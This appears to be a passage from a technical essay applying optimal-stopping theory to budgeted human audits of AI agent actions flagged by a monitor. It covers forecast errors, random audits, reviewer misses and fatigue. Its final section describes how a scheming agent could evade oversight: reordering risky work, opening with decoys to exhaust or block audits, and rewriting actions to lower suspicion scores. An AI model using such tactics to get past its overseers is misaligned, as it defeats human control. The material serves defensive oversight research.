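They then change the distribution so that such actions are much more common and, very rarely, an action is worth vastly more. The overseer has to decide whether to audit the first valuable action before seeing how common such actions are. An overseer who audits it promptly will usually have no audit left for the vastly more valuable one, and so gets less than 1/*e* on the new distribution. An overseer who hesitates gets less than 74.5% on the original distribution.

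The proof shows only that an overseer who keeps the full 1/*e* must fall short of 74.5% by at least a few billionths. The three-phase rule falls short by 38 percentage points. The best possible trade-off lies somewhere between, and nobody has found it. For the aim of auditing the top action, Bai and colleagues similarly prove that no rule can combine the 58% chance possible with a correct forecast and the secretary rule's 37%.

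### How small an error can ruin a forecast

Kehne and Kesselheim show that a nearly correct forecast can be almost useless. Suppose the forecast is that all 1,000 flagged actions are harmless, but each has a 1% chance of being serious. The forecast is correct for about 99% of the actions, but all the harm comes from the other ten or so, and the overseer knows nothing about how their values are distributed.

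The overseer is therefore in the same position as someone without a forecast. As the expected number of serious actions grows, the best possible guarantee falls towards 1/*e*. The number needed to bring it close to 1/*e* doesn't depend on the horizon *n*, so even a forecast error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* can lower the guarantee this far. Logs are least informative about these rare, serious actions. If one action in 1,000 is disastrous, there is a 37% chance that a log of 1,000 actions contains no disaster.

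A ceiling on the harm gives a little protection against a wrong forecast. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, cite an earlier result by Paul Dütting and Thomas Kesselheim that an error of *ε* in the forecast causes a loss of up to about *nε* times the highest possible value, where *n* is the number of actions. For 1,000 actions, the loss from an error of 0.01% could be a tenth of that value. With an error of 1%, the bound is ten times the highest value, so it guarantees nothing.

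Forecasts matter even more when each action has its own distribution and the actions arrive in a fixed order, as in the basic prophet inequality. Kehne and Kesselheim observe that robustness is then at most of order 1/*n*, about what an overseer gets by picking an action at random. The previous section's guarantee of one-half therefore depends entirely on the forecast.

### Forecasting only the highest value

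Brüstle and colleagues study a different kind of forecast. The overseer knows the distribution of each action's audit value and also receives an estimate of the highest value in this particular deployment. The estimate is conservative, meaning it never exceeds the true highest value, and it is at least a share *α* of that value. For example, a company might know that its agent will carry out a migration worth at least $50,000 to audit. The overseer would then skip any action worth less than that.

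An overseer who knows *α* can secure 1/(2 − *α*) of the prophet's result, which is 67% if *α* is one-half and 100% if the estimate is exact. An overseer who doesn't know *α* can still secure the usual 50% if the estimate is useless and 75% if it is exact. No policy that guarantees the 50% can secure more than 75% when the estimate is exact.

The overseer audits the first action whose value reaches both the estimate and a base threshold. If the base threshold is too high, the overseer can miss out even with a good estimate. Suppose the first of two actions is worth 1 for certain, and the second is worth 2 half the time and otherwise nothing. With a base threshold of 2, which is a median of the highest value, the overseer passes on the first action even when the estimate is exactly 1, and so gets only two-thirds of the prophet's expected value. Brüstle and colleagues set a lower base threshold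 so that a good estimate can determine which action is audited.

Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. If the estimate could be too high by any amount, consistency and robustness can total at most 100%, so an overseer who insists on a robustness of 50% gains nothing from the estimate. If it could be too high by at most a known factor, the overseer can scale it down before using it.

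### Learning from one past example

An overseer who has one past example of each action doesn't need a forecast. Wang (2018), in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set*, sets the threshold at the highest value among these examples, as in the earlier rule for old logs. This restores the guarantee of one-half, even if each action has a different distribution.

To see why, suppose the three highest values are 12, 8 and 5, from three different actions, and the next is 3, from the same action as the 12. Each action's old and new values come from the same distribution, so a coin toss for each action could have decided which was which. The prophet gets 12 if the 12 is new (probability 1/2), 8 if the 12 is old and the 8 is new (1/4), and otherwise 5 or 3 (1/8 each), for an average of 9.

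In the worst order, the least valuable action above the threshold arrives first. The overseer then gets 12 if the 12 is new and the 8 is old (probability 1/4), 8 if the 5 is the highest old value (1/8), and 5 if all three are new (1/8). This averages 4.625, just over half of 9. Because the argument assumes the worst order, the guarantee holds even against an almighty adversary, an opponent who sees every value and then chooses the order of arrival.

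An overseer who lowers the threshold to be safe loses the guarantee. Suppose one action is always worth $1,000 and a later one is very rarely worth a fortune. The highest old value is usually $1,000, so an overseer who sets the threshold at 90% of it will audit the first action and miss the later one even when it is worth a fortune. With the threshold at exactly $1,000 and ties broken at random, the overseer would keep the audit for the later action half the time.

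Kehne and Kesselheim cite earlier results that, even if all the values come from one distribution, a log much shorter than the new stream can't raise the guarantee above 1/*e*, while one several times as long can bring it close to 74.5%. Their own rule can also take its threshold from a log, and its robustness then holds even if someone has falsified the entries.

### Learning during the deployment

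The overseer can also learn from the new actions as they arrive. In an example adapted from *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026), the overseer has one audit for three actions. In 99% of deployments, each action has a 10% chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. In the other 1%, something is badly wrong with the agent, and each action has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and is otherwise worth $10,000.

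If the first action is worth nothing, the deployment must be of the ordinary kind, and the overseer should audit the next action that is worth $10,000. But if the first action is worth $10,000, the chance that something is badly wrong rises from 1% to 8%, and the overseer should leave that action unaudited in case a $1 million action follows. An overseer who learns from earlier actions averts about $4,580 on average, compared with $3,860 under the best policy that ignores them.

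However, learning does little to improve the guarantee. AmaniHamedani and colleagues prove that when the true distribution is one of many candidates, the best competitive ratio is barely above 1/*e*. If the actions within each candidate forecast also have different distributions, the ratio falls in proportion to the number of candidates. But they give an algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best policy without foresight. An overseer with several plausible forecasts can therefore use them well and still do much worse than the prophet. *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations* (2026) reports that learning becomes more useful if audit values depend in a known way on observable features of each action.

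These results are all for one audit. With a large budget, the overseer can correct the threshold after every decision, without forecasting the values. *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty* (Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar, 2022) builds on such a method. With twenty audits for 1,000 actions, the target is one audit per fifty actions. The overseer might lower the threshold by $20 after each action it lets through and raise it by $980 after each audit, so the threshold settles where one action in fifty exceeds it. If the work turns out riskier than expected, the threshold rises before the budget runs out.

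When the budget grows in proportion to the horizon *n*, the method's loss relative to the prophet grows only as √*n*. With twenty audits, that loss could still be a large share of the total. The overseer also has to know *n* to set the target.

### When the deployment could end at any time

If the overseer knows how likely the deployment is to continue, the only change to the dynamic programme is to multiply the value of keeping the audit by the probability that another action will come. Suppose audit values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the current action is equally likely to be the last or to be followed by exactly one more. The threshold is then 0.25, instead of the 0.5 it would be if another action were certain.

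Giambartolomei, Mallmann-Trenn and Saona (2025), in *IID Prophet Inequality with Random Horizon*, ask when a single fixed threshold is enough. They assume one audit, values from one known distribution, and a random horizon whose distribution the overseer also knows. They set the threshold so that, in a deployment of average length, the expected number of actions above it is one. This threshold secures at least half of the prophet's result for a broad family of horizons called the 𝒢 class.

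Whether a horizon belongs to this class depends on how it compares with one that has the same average length but a constant chance of ending after each action. It belongs if, for every threshold, the deployment is no more likely to end before an action exceeds that threshold than it would be under the constant-chance horizon. The class includes fixed end dates and any deployment whose risk of ending stays constant or rises over time.

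For long deployments, the overseer is also guaranteed at least half of the prophet's result if the standard deviation of the horizon is at most about 77% of its average. Suppose a deployment is equally likely to last 1,000 or 3,000 actions. The average is 2,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000, or 50% of the average. The overseer sets the threshold so that each action has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding it. At least one action exceeds it in 39% of the short deployments and 78% of the long ones. By Giambartolomei and colleagues' argument, the average of these, about 59%, is also a lower bound on the share of the prophet's result that the overseer gets.

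Pilot projects can be harder, because many fail early and the survivors run long. If 90% end after 100 actions and the rest after 9,100, the average length is 1,000 actions, but the same calculation guarantees only 19%. Giambartolomei and colleagues prove that, for some horizons of this general kind, no single threshold guarantees any fixed share.

Their hardest case combines horizons spread over many orders of magnitude with audit values that are occasionally enormous. The overseer then needs a threshold that changes as actions arrive. A secretary rule designed for the longest possible deployment secures a fixed share, even though it audits nothing in most deployments, because the rare long ones account for most of the harm. If the horizon can have any distribution, no policy can guarantee a fixed share, even if the overseer knows the distribution.

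### A budget spent too early

Suppose the company plans twenty audits for 1,000 flagged actions and then extends the deployment to 3,000 without adding any. An overseer who followed the original plan has no audits left for the last 2,000 actions. The opposite mistake is to ration the audits for 3,000 actions and see the deployment withdrawn after 1,000. The cost of each mistake depends on the audit values, as these approximate shares of the prophet's total show:

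| Audit values | Planned for 1,000, but 3,000 came | Planned for 3,000, but 1,000 came |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 99% | 37% |
| 1% worth $100,000, 4% worth $10,000, the rest almost nothing | 54% | 91% |
| One in 1,000 very serious, the rest almost nothing | 33% | nearly 100% |

If the values of actions are uniformly distributed, the best twenty of 1,000 actions are worth almost as much as the best twenty of 3,000, so the main danger is leaving audits unused. When rare actions do most of the harm, the overseer loses far more by running out of audits. An AI agent's harm probably follows this second pattern, so planning for a long deployment seems better when the end date is uncertain.

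An overseer who doesn't know the distribution can hedge by lowering the target rate of spending over time. Balseiro and colleagues do this for a horizon that lies between a known minimum and maximum. If the range is 1,000 to 3,000 actions, one such schedule uses about ten of the twenty audits on the first 1,000 actions, six or seven on the next 1,000 and the rest on the last 1,000. By their general bound, the schedule achieves at least 48% of the prophet's total for any horizon in the range, provided the budget is large enough that random variation has little effect.

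Hedging helps most when the range of possible lengths is wide. If the longest possible deployment is a hundred times the shortest, an overseer who plans for any single length can guarantee at most 10%, while a falling schedule can guarantee about 18%. No policy can do much better, because the best possible guarantee shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the range. Making a short plan and renewing it whenever the deployment continues doesn't work, because the first plan would use up the whole budget.

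A simpler option for a company that controls its own end dates is to require any manager who extends the deployment to supply twenty more audits for every additional 1,000 flagged actions.

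## Errors in suspicion scores and in human review

All the stopping rules above treat the audit value *X* of the current action as known, even when the forecast of later values is wrong. In practice, *X* is an estimate too, because the monitor's estimate of how likely an action is to be harmful can be wrong, and the reviewer can miss harm more often than the company assumes. Measuring these errors takes audits that the overseer could otherwise use to avert harm.

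### Harm that nobody looks for

An overseer who audits only actions with high suspicion scores learns how often the monitor raises false alarms. These audits don't show how often it misses harm, because nobody checks the low-scoring actions. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which whether anyone learns the truth about a case depends on an earlier decision about that case. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long called a similar problem verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they will overestimate the share of ill patients that their first examination catches.

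A classifier can pass the usual check, a review of the items it flagged, and still miss most of what it should find. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Its false-positive rate was below 1%, so someone who checked only the postings labelled remote would have found the labels highly accurate, but the model missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once.

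Something similar may happen when a monitor reads a long record of an agent's work. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three language-model judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length caused the drop.

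### Auditing low scores at random

The remedy is to give every action a known, positive probability π of being audited. If an audit made with probability 1% finds harm, that action stands for about 100 similar ones. Inverse-probability weighting adds up 1/π over all the harmful actions found, which gives an estimate of the total number of harmful actions that is right on average.

Suppose 10,000 actions have low scores and the overseer audits each with probability 1%. The hundred or so audits find two harmful actions, so the estimate is 2/0.01 = 200. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about

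√(2 × 0.99)/0.01 ≈ 141

The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25 to 700. Even if the audits had found nothing, there could still have been 200 harmful actions, because auditing 1% of actions would miss all of them 13% of the time. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many audits.

A hundred audits is five times the company's budget in the running example. If the company instead reserved five of its twenty audits for random checks of the 950 lowest-scored flagged actions, each harmful action found would count as 190 harmful actions. But if ten of the 950 were harmful, the five audits would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of them.

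The reserve may not cost much, though. In the earlier example where 1% of flagged actions are worth $100,000 and 4% are worth $10,000, giving up five of twenty audits reduces the harm averted by roughly 5%, because they would mostly have gone to the $10,000 actions. A company that runs the same agent and monitor in many deployments could pool the random audits and eventually get a useful estimate. (Random audits can also deter an agent that plans around the policy.)

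### Combining scores with audits

The weighted count ignores the scores of the actions that nobody audited. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, use both. For each of *n* actions, let *F* be the monitor's score, *A* be 1 if the overseer audits the action and 0 otherwise, and *Y* be what an audit would find, here 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimated rate of harm is

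(1/*n*) Σ *F*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*A*ᵢ/πᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *F*ᵢ)

The first term is the rate that the scores imply. The second corrects it using the monitor's errors on audited actions, each weighted by 1/π. If all 10,000 low-scored actions have a score of 0.5%, the scores imply 50 harmful actions. The two harmful actions found by auditing add 2 × 0.995/0.01 = 199, and the 98 harmless ones subtract 98 × 0.005/0.01 = 49. The corrected total is again 200.

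Informative scores make the estimate more precise, but using them to choose which actions to audit helps more. Suppose all 200 harmful actions are among 1,000 actions with a score of 20%, and the other 9,000 have a score of zero. Using the scores in the formula reduces the standard error from 141 to 126. If the overseer also shifts the audits so that about 90 go to the 1,000 higher-scoring actions and ten to the rest, the standard error falls to about 40.

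Ao and colleagues prove that, for a given average audit rate, the best π for each kind of action is proportional to the typical size of the monitor's error on it. In simulations with synthetic data, where the task was to find the best of four AI systems, a rule based on this result cost 48% to 50% less than auditing everything at a uniform 10% rate. Their later paper, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), applies the method to customer-support tickets, where it picked the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of audits by about 90%.

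A very low audit probability π makes the estimate unstable. If one of the 9,000 actions with a score of zero were harmful and an audit found it, it would add 900 to the estimate. In Farahat's data, one reading could stand for 300 postings, and the largest group of postings not labelled remote accounted for most of the uncertainty. Setting π to zero for some kind of action is worse, because the company then can't estimate the harm from that kind, however many other actions it audits. The company must also record π for every action when it decides whether to audit it, since it can't reliably reconstruct π later.

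Random audits are needed even when suspicion scores are available. Ao and colleagues prove that if the monitor's bias can differ between two systems, no number of scores can reliably show which system is better. They also prove that a plain average of selectively audited cases can stay wrong however many cases are audited.

Measuring the monitor's error rates once and reusing them for later agents is risky too, because agents may do different kinds of work. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents by Ameur and colleagues, reusing the rates led to an average error of 24.5 percentage points in one agent's estimated success rate. With random audits and weighting, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent.

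### Checking the estimate repeatedly

An overseer will probably want to update the estimate after every audit and act as soon as it looks bad. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals don't account for this repeated checking. Each one has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one misses it grows with every check. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however often the overseer checks and whenever the audits stop.

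Ameur and colleagues build such an interval from imaginary bets. For each possible rate, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that rate after every task, using the weighted corrections described above. If the rate is the true one, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected balance stays at $1, so the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. At any moment, the interval contains every rate for which the balance is below $20. The overseer can change the audit probabilities in response to earlier results, as long as the probabilities are known and stay above a fixed minimum.

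Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of 3,000 tasks and checked the intervals after every task. The confidence sequence contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of the streams, compared with 53.5% for ordinary intervals. Its intervals were wider on average at the end of the streams, so an overseer would need more audits to reach a firm conclusion. The guarantee also requires the true rate to stay constant, which is a reasonable assumption for an unchanging agent on independent tasks. If the company updates the agent halfway through, the guarantee no longer holds.

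### Adjusting the threshold from audit results

An overseer may care more about limiting the harm that escapes audit than about estimating it. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for keeping the share of an AI system's errors that escape audit close to a target *α*. Applied to suspicion scores, the rule has the overseer audit every action that scores above a threshold and spot-check the rest with probability *γ*. If a spot check finds an error, the threshold falls sharply, because many other errors probably escaped audit. If an ordinary audit finds an error, the threshold rises slightly. With a 10% target and 1% spot checks, the fall is 890 times as large as the rise.

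This works even if the scores are useless, though the overseer may then have to audit nearly everything. The gap between the actual share of errors that escape and the target is at most

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/(expected number of errors)

where *η* sets the size of the adjustments. With 1% spot checks and 200 harmful actions, the 1/*γ* term alone is 50 percentage points, so the guarantee is almost worthless. It becomes useful when there are many thousands of errors. The rule also has no fixed budget, so a company with twenty audits couldn't follow it for long.

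Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on human-labelled language-model responses to unsafe requests, using scores from GPT-5.4. The share of unsafe responses that escaped was close to the target on one benchmark and slightly above it on the other for two of the three methods. But 21% to 30% of the responses were unsafe, probably a much higher rate than a company would see among its agent's actions.

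### A test of gated audits

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested selective audits on recorded actions of AI agents. The auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than a person. A set of fixed rules, called a gate, selected the actions to audit, such as sending data out after reading something sensitive. The auditor then read the steps before each selected action and judged whether the action was harmful. Claude also tuned the gate's rules and the audit instructions on a separate set of runs. The test covered 149 runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

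| | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The tuned gate cut the number of audits by 71% and led to 59 detections, compared with 66 when Claude audited everything. The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the gated audit missed. In five of them, the gate did not send the crucial action to Claude. In the other five, Claude audited the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. The gate had no random checks, so a company using it would not have learned about the first five. Zhang and colleagues could count them only because they had also had Claude audit every action.

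The detection rates partly reflect refusals by Anthropic's safeguards, which sometimes would not process an audit request, usually because the record contained harmful material. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the tuned gate's 59 detections rest only on refusals. If refusals were not counted, the detection rate would be at least 55.6% for the tuned gate and at least 64.2% for the full audit. The false alarm rate also varied, and on a separate validation set the tuned gate wrongly flagged 24.2% of safe runs.

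More than half of the test runs were unsafe. If only 1% of runs were unsafe and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one flagged run in nine would be unsafe. A person checking those flags would see mostly harmless runs, which can make people miss the harmful ones.

### What human reviewers miss

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in medical images. When 10% of the images showed cancer, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous images on average. A majority vote among seven students appeared to miss even more, because voting increases errors when the typical voter is wrong more often than right.

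A company could instead act if either of two reviewers objected. With a 51% miss rate and independent errors, both would miss a harmful action 26% of the time. But reviewers who rarely see harm tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would probably be higher. Using two reviewers also takes two audits and raises more false alarms. Practice may reduce misses while using less of the budget. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancer, and people missed fewer of these when half of their practice images showed cancer than when 20% did.

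People also miss errors in agents' work without realizing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They readily noticed failures that showed up in the tests but often missed defects that didn't, and they remained highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) redesigned the display people use to review an agent's steps. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Experts miss many errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

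An engineer who spends a morning on one suspicious action may do much better than this. But the reviewer's chance of noticing harm is part of *X*, so misjudging it can change which action to audit. In the first section, a reviewer had a 60% chance of spotting a mistaken deletion of backups, which made the audit worth $6,000. If the true chance is 25%, that audit is worth $2,500, less than the $2,700 for auditing the refund.

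Missed harm also makes the estimates from random audits too low. If reviewers miss half of the harmful actions they see, the two found among 10,000 low-scored actions imply a total of about 400 harmful actions, not 200. Gibbs and colleagues assume that an audit reveals the truth, as do Ameur and colleagues. A company could estimate its reviewers' miss rate by planting known errors, but each planted error uses up an audit.

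### When more escalations make review worse

Reviewers may also become less careful as the overseer sends them more actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity see approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without examining them, as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action. Requests can also leave out information that reviewers need. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that showed users a command but not what it would do to their files.

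In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then tires. The chance of catching danger at review number *ℓ* is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, this chance is 100% for the first 25 reviews, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose 20 of 125 actions are dangerous, including ten of the 25 with the highest suspicion scores and sixteen of the top 50. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's work, escalating 25 actions catches ten dangerous ones, escalating 50 catches about fourteen, and escalating all 125 catches fewer than ten. The extra harmless actions tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

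In Turan's simulations, the best policy escalated 64% of actions when the capacity was 10 or 25, and 72% when it was 50. With a capacity of 25, the best policy let through 42% of dangerous actions, compared with 57% when the overseer escalated everything.

This rise and fall comes from a model in which Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires and did not fit the formula to data from people. A simulated attack, in which harmless requests wear the reviewer down before a malicious one arrives, is also a modelling result. Turan did measure how language models scored 125 actions that Turan had labelled by hand, and how far three reviewers agreed about the risk of those actions. The reviewers were also language models, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

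A company that runs twenty audits in three months does one every four or five days, so the number of audits alone is unlikely to tire anyone. Fatigue matters more if the same engineer also answers hundreds of routine approval requests, or if the company replaces the twenty long audits with many quick ones. Turan's formula would probably exaggerate fatigue over three months, because the modelled reviewer never recovers, even overnight.

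## Agents that choose when suspicious actions arrive

An agent that knows the audit policy can reorder its work, for example by leaving the riskiest jobs until the audits have run out. Mathematicians have worked out how much worse the overseer does as a result, under several assumptions about what the opponent knows and controls. Their theorems are about sequences of numbers, so any conclusion about AI agents is an inference.

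### Four kinds of opponent

Dinev and Weinberg (2023), in *Simple and Optimal Online Contention Resolution Schemes for k-Uniform Matroids*, distinguish three opponents who control only the order of arrival. The weakest fixes the order in advance, knowing the distribution of each value but not the value itself. An AI agent of this kind would choose the order of its actions for all three months on the first day, knowing that migrations are riskier than refunds but not how the monitor will score any particular migration or refund. If every action's value comes from the same distribution, this agent gains nothing, because it has no reason to prefer one order over another.

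A stronger opponent adapts the order of its actions, choosing each one after seeing everything the overseer has seen so far. Such an agent would notice which of its actions people audit and reschedule the rest accordingly.

*Oracle-Augmented Prophet Inequalities* (Har-Peled, Harb and Livanos, 2024) defines the almighty adversary as one that knows every value and the policy's random choices before it orders the actions. To match this adversary, an agent would have to draft all 1,000 flagged actions in advance, run a copy of the monitor on each, and predict the overseer's random numbers. Few real agents could do all this, but a guarantee against such an agent also holds against every weaker one that controls only the order.

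The strongest opponent controls its actions' suspicion scores as well as their timing. It can rewrite an action until the score drops, or raise any number of alarms.

The table shows what share of the prophet's expected total an overseer can guarantee with 1,000 flagged actions. In the first three rows, the values are independent and the overseer knows their distributions.

| Opponent | One audit | Twenty audits |
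|---|---|---|
| Fixes the order in advance | 50% | at least 79% |
| Adapts the order | 50% | at least 79% |
| Almighty adversary | 50% | at least 79% |
| Also chooses the values | 0.1% | about 2% |

An overseer who knows the distributions is therefore much more vulnerable to an agent that controls the values than to one that controls only the order. An overseer who instead relies on random order, as secretary rules do, is far more vulnerable to an agent that controls the order.

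### How a decoy defeats the secretary rule

With one audit for 1,000 flagged actions, the 1/*e* rule skips the first 368 and audits the next action that outranks everything before it. Bradac, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Algorithms for the Secretary Problem* that a single high value at the start defeats this rule. If the agent opens with a decoy whose audit value is higher than any other, no later action outranks it and the overseer never uses the audit, even if the other 999 actions arrive in random order. The three-phase rule that combines a forecast with rankings fails in the same way because it also audits only actions that outrank all earlier ones.

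A larger budget doesn't help much. Kleinberg's rule for twenty audits skips the first 23 actions, then sets each threshold at one of the ten highest values seen so far. If ten of the skipped actions are decoys, they hold all ten of those values, so no ordinary action reaches a threshold and all twenty audits go unused.

### Ordinary mistakes mixed with hostile timing

Bradac and colleagues ask what the overseer can still achieve when an adversary times only some of the actions. They call their model the Byzantine secretary problem, after computer scientists' term for parts of a system that may behave in any way. The adversary sets the values of all the actions and decides when the hostile ones arrive. The ordinary actions then arrive at independent random times. The overseer knows the total number of actions but not which ones are hostile. This could describe an agent whose suspicious actions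 are mostly honest mistakes but occasionally part of a scheme.

The overseer can't match the prophet on the hostile actions, because the adversary could give them nearly all the value and put them in the worst order. The benchmark is therefore the best total available from the ordinary actions, excluding the most valuable of them.

Suppose there are nine hostile actions, each worth more than the last, and one ordinary action worth more than any of them. The ordinary action is equally likely to come at any point in the series. The overseer sees values rise until it arrives, and its arrival looks like just another rise, so an overseer with one audit has at most a 1 in 10 chance of choosing it. With *r* hostile actions, the chance is at most 1/(*r* + 1).

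With one audit, the aim is to do as well as the second-best ordinary action. The overseer could watch the first half of the deployment and audit the first later action that beats everything seen so far. With probability 1/4, the second-best ordinary action falls in the first half and the best in the second. In that case, the rule succeeds unless the agent has placed a more valuable decoy in the first half. But such a decoy gives the overseer information, because its value is an upper bound on the value of any action the rule has missed.

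*Robust Secretary and Prophet Algorithms for Packing Integer Programs* (Argue, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses this information in a search. The overseer records the values from the first quarter of the deployment, about 250 of them, as candidate thresholds. It then divides the rest of the deployment into short periods and, in each one, audits the first action whose value is above the median of the remaining candidates. If it finds such an action, it discards the lower half of the candidates. Otherwise, it discards the upper half. After about eight periods, no candidates are left.

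To defeat the simple rule in every period, an agent must put a valuable decoy in each one, and these decoys let the search succeed. If the second-best ordinary action came in the first quarter, its value was among the candidates. By the time the search has eliminated that candidate, the overseer has audited something at least as valuable.

The full procedure takes a number of audits proportional to log *n*. An overseer with only one audit has to choose at random which of these to carry out, so the chance of success falls to order 1/log *n*. An overseer with enough audits for the full procedure would keep a fixed chance of success however long the stream was.

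Argue and colleagues guarantee that the average value averted with one audit is at least a share of order 1/log\* *n* of the benchmark, where log\* *n* is the number of times you must take the logarithm of *n* before the result is 1 or less. It is 4 for 1,000 actions and at most 5 for any stream a company could ever see, but the guarantee also contains an unspecified constant.

With a large enough budget, the overseer can come as close to the benchmark as desired. Bradac and colleagues first reserve the whole budget for the most valuable actions, then gradually release it for less valuable ones if too few of the most valuable arrive. However, ignoring constants, their proof needs a budget of billions of audits to keep the shortfall to 10% with 1,000 flagged actions.

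Ghuge, Singla and Wang (2025), in *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation*, need only about 1/*ε*² audits for a shortfall of *ε*, or 100 for 10%, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Their threshold at any moment is

starting threshold × *e*^(*δ* × (audits used − audits planned by now))

If *δ* is 0.2, an overseer who has used five more audits than planned has a threshold 2.7 times as high as one who is on schedule. An agent that tries to use up the budget early therefore has to send increasingly valuable decoys. Twenty audits are too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, but the rule would still slow down such an attack.

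All these results protect the overseer's ability to deal with ordinary mistakes, but they don't guarantee that the overseer will catch anything hostile. If the overseer audits a hostile action, the action's full audit value counts towards the total, so the theorems assume that decoys are as dangerous as they look. Auditing twenty harmless decoys with an apparent audit value of $100,000 each would count as averting $2 million of harm, even though it averted none.

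Leaving the best ordinary action out of the benchmark could matter even more. If one mistake is worth $1 million to audit and all the others are worth $10,000 each, the benchmark for twenty audits is $200,000, which an overseer could reach without catching the $1 million mistake. Bradac and colleagues can include the best action in the benchmark when there are many audits, provided the overseer starts with a very rough estimate of its value.

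### Why a fixed threshold survives any reordering

An overseer who knows the distributions has a simpler defence, which is to use a single threshold *t*. The proof that this secures half of the prophet's result does not depend on the order of arrival. It counts an action's excess over *t* only when no other action reaches *t*, and in that case the audit is still available wherever the agent places the action. The guarantee therefore holds even if the agent sees every value before choosing the order.

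In the earlier example, the permission change comes before the migration, which is already the worst order for the overseer. Even an almighty agent therefore can't reduce the overseer's share below 68%.

The same reasoning applies to larger budgets. With twenty audits, the overseer is sure to gain an action's excess over the threshold if fewer than twenty other actions reach it. Chawla and colleagues' 79% guarantee for a fixed threshold therefore also holds against an almighty adversary.

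An agent can exploit a threshold that changes over time. When audit values are uniform between 0 and 1 and one audit is left, the best threshold is 0.996 with 500 actions to go but 0.742 with five. An agent with an action whose audit value is 0.95 should run it early, when the overseer will let it pass, but it can do this only if it knows the value beforehand. Dinev and Weinberg note that the adaptive policy of Jiang and colleagues keeps its guarantee against an opponent who adapts the order of actions without seeing future values.

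Dinev and Weinberg also describe an earlier adaptive policy whose guarantee holds even against an almighty adversary. The overseer needs one past example of each action. With twenty audits, the eleven highest past values each set the threshold for one audit, and the other nine audits all use the eleventh-highest value. The overseer audits a new action if its value exceeds the threshold of any unused audit, and uses up the audit with the highest such threshold. With *k* audits, the share lost is on the order of 1/√*k*, as it is when the sequence of actions is fixed in advance.

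These guarantees cover the total, but an agent might care about getting one action past the overseer. Suppose the overseer wants to guarantee every eligible action a minimum chance of an audit. When the order is fixed in advance, that chance can be within order 1/√*k* of certainty. Dinev and Weinberg prove that the gap must be at least of order √(log *k*/*k*) against an almighty adversary. The agent can therefore shield one action more easily than it can reduce the total by the same proportion.

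A few extra audits help a lot when the overseer cares only about the most valuable action it audits. Results by Har-Peled and colleagues imply that, against an almighty adversary, an overseer can secure at least 68% of the highest value on average with two audits, and about 91% with five.

The choice of threshold matters more once the agent can raise some values. If it can't, setting the threshold at either the median of the highest value or half its average guarantees half of the prophet's result. Immorlica, Singla and Waggoner (2020), in *Prophet Inequalities with Linear Correlations and Augmentations*, show that only the threshold at half the average is robust to such increases.

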